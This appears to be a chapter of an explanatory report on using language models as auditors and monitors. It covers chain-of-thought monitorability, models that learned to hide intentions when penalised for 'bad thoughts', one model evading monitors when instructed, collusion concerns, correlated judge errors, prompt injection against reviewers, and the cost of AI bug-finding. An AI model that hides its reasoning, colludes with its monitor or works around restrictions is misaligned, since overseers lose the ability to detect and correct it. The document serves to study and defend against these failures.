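OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from 24 test environments with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and final answers, and it generally did better when the agent wrote more reasoning. The score depended on both recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passed, so a monitor couldn't do well by flagging everything.

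Monitorability tests are hard to grade. In some of them, the monitor flagged an agent whose reasoning openly used a hint that the testers had planted, but this was counted as a false alarm when the hint hadn't visibly changed the final answer. OpenAI decided to leave out two groups of tests until it could fix such problems. A small change in a monitorability score may therefore come from the grading rather than the model.

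Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when the company penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intentions. A developer that trained its models to avoid the monitor's alerts could therefore end up with fewer alerts but almost as much misbehaviour.

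Models might also learn to control their reasoning without such training. To track this, OpenAI asks models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model would also be poor at disguising its reasoning from a monitor.

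GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse on this point. OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the chain of thought. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitor. The results are therefore little evidence of how often Astra would do so without being told to.

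The decline makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, which may be true. But if they depended partly on the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less about its intentions would also have received fewer flags. To separate the two explanations, testers would need to grade the results of the agents' actions without relying on what the agents wrote.

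Future model designs could make reasoning even less readable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. The experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

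OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their chain of thought. Some already exist. The probes in its newer system use the model's internal activity, and the network tool that raised the alert on 27 June worked without access to the agents' reasoning.

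## Shared blind spots and misleading input

Many of the systems described so far use more than one auditor. Cloudflare has a second model try to disprove each finding, and OpenAI passes suspicious trajectories through several layers of monitoring. Two auditors that each catch 70% of problems would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but they often catch fewer because they tend to miss the same things. Both can also fail at once if somebody has written the audited material to mislead them.

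### How much a second auditor adds

Suppose the bank has two models check every chatbot reply and blocks a reply if either of them flags it. Each model misses 30% of the replies that break the policy. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if knowing that one auditor missed a reply tells us nothing about whether the other did. With equal miss rates, it is 1 if they miss exactly the same replies. The first term is what two independent auditors would miss, and the second is the extra overlap. For 1,000 replies that break the policy:

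| Correlation | Replies both auditors miss | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.25 | about 143 | about 53% |
| 0.5 | 195 | 35% |
| 1 | 300 | 0% |

If two auditors each catch 70% of violations in testing and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 35% of what the first missed. Together they miss about 195 of every 1,000 violating replies. A weaker second auditor that makes different mistakes can be the better choice. If it missed 40% of violations but its misses had a correlation of only 0.1 with the first auditor's, the pair would miss about 142.

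The same arithmetic applies to false alarms when a second model checks the first one's findings. If each model wrongly flags 20% of harmless code, both will wrongly flag 4% of it when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

Two auditors can make correlated errors without resembling each other. Suppose half the violations are obvious and both auditors always catch them, while the other half are subtle and each auditor independently misses 60%. Each misses 30% of all violations, and both miss the same 18%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.43. Human reviewers would have the same problem. Missing information has a similar effect. If neither model has a list of the company's confidential fields, the remedy is to give both of them the list, since replacing one wouldn't supply it.

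### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

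Random guessing is a weak baseline. People who write exams include tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. The 60% measures which mistake the models made, not how often they were wrong on the same questions, so it isn't a value of $\rho$. But it suggests that models share misconceptions, which matters when one model checks another's claims from memory. If the bank's chatbot and its auditor both learned the same wrong tax rule, the auditor will approve the mistake.

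Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In the larger set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for other features, and in the smaller set only about 2 points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect in the smaller set, where more accurate models agreed more on their remaining errors even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found one pair, from Google and a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no published connection between the two models. Comparing that pair's answers would have exposed almost none of the errors on those questions.

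*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 problems and found 160 that all of them answered incorrectly. If each model had independently failed on half the problems, the expected number would be practically zero. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. Mistakes in the answer key may explain a few of the 160, but are unlikely to explain them all.

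Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how this similarity affects judging. Their similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. Without this correction, two models that are each right 90% of the time would look very similar just because both are usually right. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

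Nine models then judged whether written answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the judged models' actual accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

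A judge without a reference answer can only check an answer against the one it would give. Even without any favouritism, it will therefore accept mistakes it would make itself and reject correct answers to questions it would get wrong. Kim and colleagues saw both effects. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from different developers and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. If the trend has continued, the best auditors are also the most likely to share the best producers' blind spots. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the similarity measurements come from multiple-choice questions. Nobody has shown that the correlation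 is as high when models read code or trajectories, where the auditor can look up evidence and run tests.

### Judges and their own model family

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own text too highly, and family preference when it does this for models from the same developer. Both are hard to measure because the answers it scores higher may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates family preference from self-preference by never letting a judge score its own output. It also reviews earlier attempts to separate bias from quality, some of which used tasks with checkable answers. It cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found family preference even when judges worked from a list of criteria.

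Other recent results are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge descriptions of images and found some self-preference in all of them. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. The evidence that models favour others from the same family was weaker. Among the Qwen models, judges favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings, but tossing a coin for each pairing would give nine or more about 7% of the time.

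*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to risks involving children, used newer models as judges and found no strong pattern of leniency towards models from their own families. A judge's taste may matter less when it applies a fairly definite standard than when it decides which answer is better, though Pombal's result suggests that criteria don't always prevent the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can also bias the verdict, in either direction. This is easy to fix in most audits, because the bank's software can leave out which model wrote the reply.

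A second model from the same family can still help somewhat. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had one model check another's judgements on factual questions that tested for too much deference to authority. With an auditor from the same family, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74%. A chain with a model from a different family did better on three of the four biases in the study, but the best outside model depended on the bias. Buyers therefore need to choose a second auditor by which of the first one's mistakes it catches, rather than by its overall score.

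### Echo's comparison of three models

A test of code reviewers in November 2026 seemed to show that different models find different flaws. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), an announcement by the software security company Echo carried by IT Business Net, reports that Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects for flaws, using the same harness. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct potential flaws remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one of the three models, 20 by two and one by all three.

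The models rated 55 of the 121 findings as high or critical, and Echo tested these by trying to exploit them automatically. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that 31 kept a high rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work. Echo announced that only 26% of findings held up at high or critical severity, but that figure is 31 divided by all 121, including those the models had rated medium or low. Yuval Saggie, the Echo researcher whom Smith interviewed, agreed that 31 of 55, or 56%, is fairer.

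The first three rows below come from Infosecurity Magazine, and the last follows from them.

| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that passed the exploit test | 25 | 8 | 9 |
| Cost of searching all three projects | $303 | $30 | $22 |
| Time | about 198 minutes | about 24 minutes | about 174 minutes |
| Cost per finding that passed | $12.12 | $3.75 | $2.44 |

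The prices reflect Echo's own access terms. GLM-5.3, one of the three models being compared, also wrote the exploits used to test all the findings, although Echo considered it the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures may therefore be real flaws that GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit. Echo didn't test findings rated medium or low, which excluded a publicly known flaw that Mythos had rated medium. The project maintainers hadn't confirmed any of the results.

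Saggie concludes that an attacker using one model may find a flaw that a defender using another model misses. This is plausible, but Echo sells a service that runs several models, and the low overlap has at least three possible causes.

The models may have complementary skills, as the reviewers at Airbnb seemed to. Results from individual projects fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven findings that passed on one project, and on another GLM-5.3 produced six that both rivals missed.

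Chance is another possible cause. In a large program, a reviewer can examine only part of the code closely, so two searches may find different flaws because they happened to look in different places. Suppose the three projects contained 288 potential flaws and each search had a one-in-six chance of finding any given one:

| Number of models that found the flaw | Echo's result | Expected from three random searches |
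|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 20 | 20 |
| Three | 1 | 1.3 |

The numbers 288 and one in six were chosen to match the first two rows, so only the third row is a test, and it is a weak one. Still, three runs of a single model could have produced Echo's headline result if each run searched at random. Each model ran only once per project, so Echo's data can't rule this out. In one example from Saggie, only Mythos found a flaw that could crash a service. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have found the flaw on a second try.

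Overlap also falls if the models raise different false alarms. If three models all found the same ten real flaws and each added 30 false ones of its own, their lists would contain 100 distinct findings and share only 10%, despite perfect agreement about the real flaws. Of Echo's 121 findings, 79 failed the exploit test or were never tested, so false alarms could account for much of the disagreement.

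Other tests also found little overlap in the flaws that models catch. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, four models flagged flaws in 53 categories across two codebases, but only two categories were common to all four models. These findings weren't validated. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 each succeeded where the other failed when they reviewed whole files.

Repeated runs help to separate skill from luck. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a bug that Claude Opus 4.6 found in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none. This looks like a difference in skill, although if luck alone decided which three of the six runs succeeded, all three would belong to the same model one time in ten. A single model's results also vary between runs. PentesterLab discusses a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently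 disclosed flaws, and considers this variation more useful than the ranking of the models.

A company deciding whether to pay for a second model should therefore compare it with running the first one again. For the price of one Mythos search at Echo, GLM-5.3 could have run nearly 14 times. If repeated runs of the first model find as many new flaws as the second model does, the company doesn't need the second.

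Echo's results are consistent with the findings on correlated errors. In the multiple-choice tests, every model answered every question, whereas Echo's models chose which code to examine. Two models might agree about any given function and still report different findings because they opened different files. The correlation matters more later, when one model checks another's finding and both judge the same code. All three of Echo's models flagged the same eight of the original 446 findings, and only one of those eight survived the filtering. The filter removed repeats as well as errors, so the other seven weren't necessarily false, but agreement between models didn't guarantee that a finding was worth reporting.

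### Using the strongest model to monitor itself

When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring its coding agents, some readers objected that the company was using its latest model to watch itself. They argued that if the model ever developed aims of its own, a copy of it might decide not to report those aims.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring, agreed that this was a concern and said OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But he thought relying mainly on the most powerful models made sense for now. The main problem OpenAI had seen, he said, was agents focusing excessively on completing a task, or appearing to complete it, which gives a monitor no obvious reason to protect them. He added that OpenAI runs several different monitors, including older models, on every trajectory.

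His reply deals with deliberate cover-ups better than with shared blind spots. An agent may treat getting around a restriction as harmless, with no intention to deceive, and its monitor may do the same. This doesn't always happen, since OpenAI's monitor did flag agents for working around restrictions. A monitor also has the advantage of a policy that directs it to look for such behaviour, while the agent is concentrating on its task. But OpenAI couldn't measure how many cases the monitor missed, so nobody knows how often the two shared a mistake.

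Adding older models is sensible because they may make different mistakes, but they are also weaker, and models from one company may share training data. In the discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one participant pointed out that older models aren't always cheaper to run, and that a small version trained to imitate the newest model might have the same faults.

OpenAI could measure how much each monitor adds by planting several hundred known cases and counting how many of the strongest monitor's misses each of the others catches. If the strongest monitor misses 60 cases, an older model that catches 25 of them is worth running even if its overall recall is mediocre, but one that catches two probably isn't.

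### Material that the producer controls

A language model used as an auditor reads material from other people or programs, and that material may be written to mislead it. A code reviewer reads the names and comments a programmer chose, a monitor reads an agent's messages and reasoning, and a model that triages alerts may read text from an intruder. The model receives this material as text alongside its written policy, and no language model separates the two with complete reliability. The wording of the material can therefore change the verdict even when the flaw or harmful action stays the same. That wording may be a prompt injection or only a misleading explanation.

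An auditor's test scores are harder to interpret when attackers are trying to evade it. If it catches 95% of the problems in a test, an attacker will look for something like the other 5%. If attackers can practise on a copy of the auditor until something gets through, its recall against them could be close to zero. A second auditor may not help much, because text that misleads one model may also mislead a similar one. The two auditors' errors could therefore be much more correlated under attack than on ordinary material.

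For this reason, some engineers reject language models as a protection against attackers. CISO Series' *Not Enough Hallucinations?* reports the view of Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models: "Don't use AI to solve your AI problem." He prefers CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which ordinary software, rather than another layer of machine learning, tracks where data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it.

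Kellogg's *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations* gives a fuller version of the argument. In his example, one model writes a database query for a user, a second model reviews it for security problems, and the application runs it if the review finds none. Kellogg argues that a competent attacker will always be able to get past the reviewer, because the user's request influences the query the reviewer reads. Extra layers of models don't change this, because the attacker's influence passes through each of them. He stresses that he is objecting to attackers' ability to force language models to make mistakes, not to the fact that the models make them.

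A security boundary is a limit that holds whatever the attacker does. For example, a database account without permission to delete records can't delete them, however someone words the request. A reviewer that blocks 99% of deletions isn't a boundary, because an attacker may find wording that gets past it.

Kellogg also thinks the review does harm, because it uses computing resources that the application needs and sometimes rejects good queries. If the application responds to each rejection by writing a new query and having it reviewed, the load grows when the system is already performing poorly, and a small fault can turn into an outage.

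He is right that the reviewer isn't a boundary, but that doesn't make it worthless. He assumes that a competent attacker always succeeds, while the many failed attacks on Anthropic's classifiers suggest that success can take a lot of work. Companies use other imperfect defences, such as spam filters and malware scanners, because they reduce the number of attacks that get through. Nobody expects them to be the only protection.

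In a different reply to Willison, CISO Series argues that models built for a particular security job can oversee other models effectively even if general ones can't. Specialised training can reduce errors, but the attacker's text can still influence the auditor's verdict. Changing what the auditor reads, or what happens when it is wrong, is a better answer to Willison.

### Limiting the damage from a misled auditor

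The most direct approach is to keep the attacker's text away from the auditor, as Shlegeris suggested for security alerts in his post for Redwood Research. This suits investigations of network activity, but it can't work for auditing generated text, where the attacker's text is what the auditor has to judge. It only partly works for code review. Software can strip out the comments, but the auditor still has to read the code, and loses any explanation the comments gave of its purpose. Shlegeris also suggests training a classifier to recognise when a model has been manipulated. Kellogg could fairly object that an attacker might get around the classifier too.

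Another approach is to let the auditor raise alerts but never grant permission. Kellogg recommends using a language model this way, to watch queries without blocking them. An attacker who misleads the auditor can then avoid an alert but gains no new access. The risk is greater if the auditor can approve actions. In Codex's auto-review mode, for instance, an attacker who misleads the second model could gain elevated permissions. An auditor that only raises alerts can still do harm if staff stop reading the logs because they assume it will catch everything. Its alerts may also come too late to stop fast attacks.

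Fixed limits enforced after the auditor's review reduce the damage a wrong verdict can cause. Suppose the web shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions by writing database queries, and a second model reviews each query before it runs.

| Database permissions behind the reviewer | What a customer can do after misleading it |
|---|---|
| Full access | Read, change or delete everyone's invoices |
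| Permission to read all invoices | Read everyone's invoices |
| Permission to read only that customer's invoices | Read their own invoices |

In the last row, invoices stay private without the reviewer's help. The reviewer can still notice attempts to get at other people's data, which the shop will want to know about. Kellogg recommends similar limits, including time limits on queries and running them on a copy of the database, but such limits aren't always possible. An administrator who deletes old backups needs permission to delete something, and no fixed rule can tell a mistaken deletion from a correct one in every case.

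Attackers also differ in how often they can try. Kellogg's attacker is an anonymous website user, who can fail many times with little consequence. If a reviewer catches 90% of attempts, 22 independent tries give this attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Shlegeris's attacker is an employee. If the company dismisses anyone it catches, the employee gets only one try, with a 10% chance of success. Kellogg's and Shlegeris's conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because each is right about the attacker he has in mind.

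The argument about employees has limits. A company can't dismiss an employee over one alert if most alerts are false, so either the monitor needs high precision or somebody has to investigate each case properly. Also, an attack that needs several steps is easier to catch only if the monitor can notice a later step after missing an earlier one. If the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each of five steps and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 1 in 100,000. If an explanation that gets one step past the monitor also works for the others, that chance is still 1 in 10.

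Kellogg sees no problem with language models reviewing code during development, since a company's own programmers usually aren't trying to harm it. That assumption is reasonable for most teams and covers much of the code review described earlier. It is less safe for open-source projects that accept changes from strangers, and for companies whose code comes from AI agents that read web pages and other people's files. In those cases, the model may be reading text from an attacker even if everyone on the team is honest.

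## Cost and versatility compared with hand-built defences

Whether a language model is cheaper than a hand-built defence depends on the total cost over a year, which is roughly

$$U + n\,(c + g\,h + m\,L)$$

Here $U$ is the cost of set-up and upkeep, $n$ is the number of items, and $c$ is the cost of checking each one. The defence flags a share $g$ of the items, and reviewing each flagged item costs $h$. A share $m$ of all items are problems that the defence misses, and each causes an average loss of $L$.

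Suppose the bank pays staff $40,000 a year to write and update the rules for its keyword filter, which costs almost nothing to run. A language model with a written policy costs $2,000 a year to maintain and $0.002 per reply to run. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the next two tables.) The model saves $38,000 a year in upkeep, so on these two costs alone it is cheaper up to 38,000 / 0.002 = 19 million replies a year, or about 52,000 a day, and the filter is cheaper above that.

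Reviews can easily outweigh both costs. If the auditor flags 1% of replies and each review costs $2 in staff time, reviews add $0.02 per reply, ten times the price of the model. The table assumes 10 million replies a year, of which 0.1% break the policy, and a loss of $50 for each missed violation.

| | Rules | Model | Model that flags too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies flagged | 2% | 1% | 3% |
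| Recall | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Upkeep | $40,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Running costs | about $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reviews | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Losses from misses | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $640,000 | $272,000 | $672,000 |

The model in the last column catches far more violations than the rules do, but it is still the most expensive choice. A bank comparing real products should therefore measure how much each one flags before considering the price per reply.

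The $2,000 for upkeep may be too low, because the bank has to test its policy again whenever the supplier changes the model. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* warns that keeping an in-house AI auditor up to date can cost more than it first appears. The firm has an interest in saying this because it sells such a tool, but these tools do need upkeep. The paper also points out that language models have made static analysis rules and tests cheaper to write. If a model helped the bank's staff halve the cost of maintaining their rules to $20,000, the break-even point would fall from 19 million replies to 9 million.

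### Screening in two stages

The cascades that Anthropic and OpenAI use for text, in which a strong model reads only what a cheap check flags, also suit other audits. With $c_1$ for the price of the cheap check, $f$ for the share it flags and $c_2$ for the price of the strong model, the average cost per item is again

$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Suppose the cheap check costs $0.002 and the strong model costs $0.10 and recognises 95% of the violations it reads.

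| Setting of the cheap check | Share it flags | Its recall | Cost per item | Recall of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 90% | $0.007 | 85.5% |
| Generous | 15% | 98% | $0.017 | 93.1% |
| No cheap check | | | $0.100 | 95.0% |

With the strict setting, even a perfect strong model would catch only 90% of violations. The generous setting costs $10,000 more per million items. If 0.1% of items are violations, the generous setting catches 76 more of them, at about $130 each. Dropping the cheap check would catch another 19 at about $4,400 each, an expense that might make sense for dangerous chemistry but not for a bank's chatbot.

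The cheap stage can also rank items instead of flagging them. In a talk in October 2025, the security researcher Caleb Gross described looking for the change that fixed a flaw in a firewall, in an update that altered about 1,500 functions. The manufacturer had published only a vague description of the flaw. His tool gave a language model short summaries of the functions in small batches and asked which were most relevant to that description. It then shuffled the functions, repeated the process and dropped those that kept ranking low, and the right function rose to the top. Someone with time to study 20 functions can take the first 20. Ranking also limits recall, since that person will miss a relevant function if the model wrongly ranks it lower.

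### What reviews and searches have cost

GitHub's Copilot can review a proposed code change in three ways, each of which combines the findings of several AI reviewers. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives the results of GitHub's own tests:

| Tier | Median price per review | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
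| Lite | $0.19 | 57% | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | $1.18 | 61% | about 4 minutes |
| Max | $7.90 | 67% | 12 minutes |

If every change contained one issue, each extra issue that Balanced caught would cost about $25, and each further one that Max caught would cost about $112. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on a smaller set of reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. The better tiers may also save reading time, as three-quarters of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three tiers.

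GitHub also compared setups at a fixed budget, which Echo's test of three models did not do. At $3 per review, two models from different companies caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in a benchmark of 219 code changes, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%.

Searching a whole codebase costs more. Niels Provos, a security engineer, writes in an article for APNIC that a search using his open-source harness costs about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $150 with Opus 4.6. Baird, in *AI as a Force Multiplier for Security Engineers*, estimates that a review by AI alone can cost a tenth or a hundredth as much as a manual one. His firm, Sigma Prime, sells audits by people who use AI, and he considers AI-only reviews too poor for software that handles large sums of money.

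These prices cover the search, whether or not it finds anything. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious. Echo's figures are much lower, at $2.44 to $12.12 per finding that passed its exploit test, but they covered only the search.

Checking can take much longer than searching. Help Net Security also describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which about 10 hours of automated analysis led to about 80 hours of validation. The researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidate flaws, so validation took about 15 minutes per candidate, or 48 minutes per confirmed flaw. Halving the analysis time would have reduced the total only from about 90 hours to about 85.

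### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated flaw-finding was a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system proved it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered it. It could also earn points for patching a flaw, judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct, and linking results that concerned the same flaw.

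According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA describes this as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

DARPA misleadingly compares the average cost of about $152 per "competition task" with rewards for human bug hunters, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of one successful submission, which might be only a correct verdict on a static analyser's warning, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. That figure is probably too high for a single system, because the seven teams duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes the two years the teams spent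 building their systems.

Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on language models. The rest paid for ordinary computing, which these systems used heavily for fuzzing. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that fuzzing alone detected 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. They ran it only on the parts of each project known to lead to a flaw, so it would have done worse in the contest.

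The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this improvement to language models. Some of these flaws appeared only with a specific kind of input, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. Random changes to a file almost never produce such an input, but a model can read the code, work out the format and write a suitable file.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching agents that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One agent wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of them. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected those for 26. Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit, which didn't fix the cause. Running both agents cost $341. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which at an assumed $50 an hour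 would cost $4,000, nearly 12 times as much.

DARPA later offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026. The prizes also rewarded work with the software's maintainers, which may be why the prizes were so much larger than $152.

### Cheaper models and cheaper tokens

Some security companies argue that a good harness matters more than an expensive model, and the contest gives this some support. Trail of Bits (2025) came second, spending $181 per point, and deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models. The winner spent about $263 per point, judging by the budget shares that Zhang and colleagues report. But the Trail of Bits system stopped working partway through the final, which reduced both its spending and its score, so the comparison isn't a reliable test of the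 models.

Fort makes the argument most strongly in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells a system that uses a mixture of models to find flaws. He gave eight cheap models the code behind two flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Claude Mythos Preview. All eight spotted a fairly simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The cheapest cost $0.11 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

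*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, objects that Fort made the task much easier for the models by picking out the relevant code and asking a question about OpenBSD that hinted at the cause. The essay also describes a test by Semgrep in which models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to search the whole files that contained the two flaws. None found either flaw. In reply, Fort points out that AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos had searched it. That is good evidence that AISLE's harness is effective, but it doesn't show that cheap models were enough, because the company uses many models.

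Fort later tested the models for a more expensive weakness, false alarms. He gave six of them the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had fixed it, three times each. Only one model classified it as safe every time, and three classified it as vulnerable every time. Suppose a cheap model scans 10,000 functions of 2,000 tokens each, which costs $2.20 at $0.11 per million tokens. If it wrongly flags 10% of them and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking the false alarms takes 250 hours. A stronger model could filter the flagged functions first, but then the company would no longer be relying on cheap models alone.

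Provos's experience suggests that a harness reduces the need for an expensive model but doesn't remove it. After he switched his harness from Claude to GLM 5.1, a model anyone can download, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. But a much smaller model couldn't complete the procedure, and he used Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw was.

GLM 5.1 didn't save him much money, however. It used an average of 27 million tokens per search, while the Claude models used about 10 million, so a search cost about as much as with Sonnet despite the lower price per token. Buyers should compare the price of a completed task:

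$$\text{price per completed task} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

Falling token prices therefore don't guarantee cheaper work. A newer model may process more text before answering, and a company may spend its savings on extra reviewers, as GitHub does in its Max tier. It is disputed whether completed tasks are getting cheaper as quickly as tokens. zkSecurity believes the cost of finding and exploiting bugs is falling exponentially, but it supports this mainly with counts of attacks, which don't measure cost. Provos's result is a single comparison, so it can't establish a trend either.

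### How versatile the models are

The claim that language models are more versatile has several parts, and some have better support than others.

Someone can change a model's task by editing a sentence. Gross used the same tool to rank 2,700 software projects, 3,000 parts of Linux and the functions in the firewall update, changing little more than the question. But it is also easy to edit the question badly. Gross says that when a ranking doesn't look right, he adjusts the prompt until the results take the shape he expects. Doing this may produce a tool that repeats the user's own assumptions, so a new wording needs testing on cases with known answers. Commercial products may not allow such edits. GitHub's scanner, for example, uses its own prompts and ignores the instruction files that projects write for AI tools.

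Models can also recognise cases that no rule describes. Many access keys have a fixed format that a rule can match, but a database password can be any string of characters. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026), GitHub has developed a classifier that identifies such passwords from the surrounding code. GitHub says the classifier could more than double the number of leaked secrets GitHub stops before they enter a project's history.

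The advantage is less certain for flaws in business logic. Baird says that about 80% of the flaws in a sample of his firm's past reviews belonged to familiar types, which models are good at spotting. He finds models much weaker at spotting flaws that depend on what an unusual system is supposed to do. Rules written for software in general can't detect those flaws, so an experienced person is still better at finding them.

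The clearest gain from using language models is probably support for more programming languages. Engineers have to build support for each language into a static analyser, while a language model has already been trained on code in most of them. GitHub uses a model to scan PHP, shell scripts and several kinds of configuration file that CodeQL, its static analyser, doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* (2026) reports that internal tests produced more than 170,000 findings in 30 days, with over 80% positive feedback from developers. Developers may approve of convincing false alarms, so this figure doesn't measure precision.

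One model can do several jobs, but it needs a separate policy, test set and harness for each. GitHub uses different systems to look for leaked passwords, flaws in code and weaknesses in AI applications. A company that buys one model for three jobs spends less on software, but it still has to test the model on each one.

### Where hand-built defences do better

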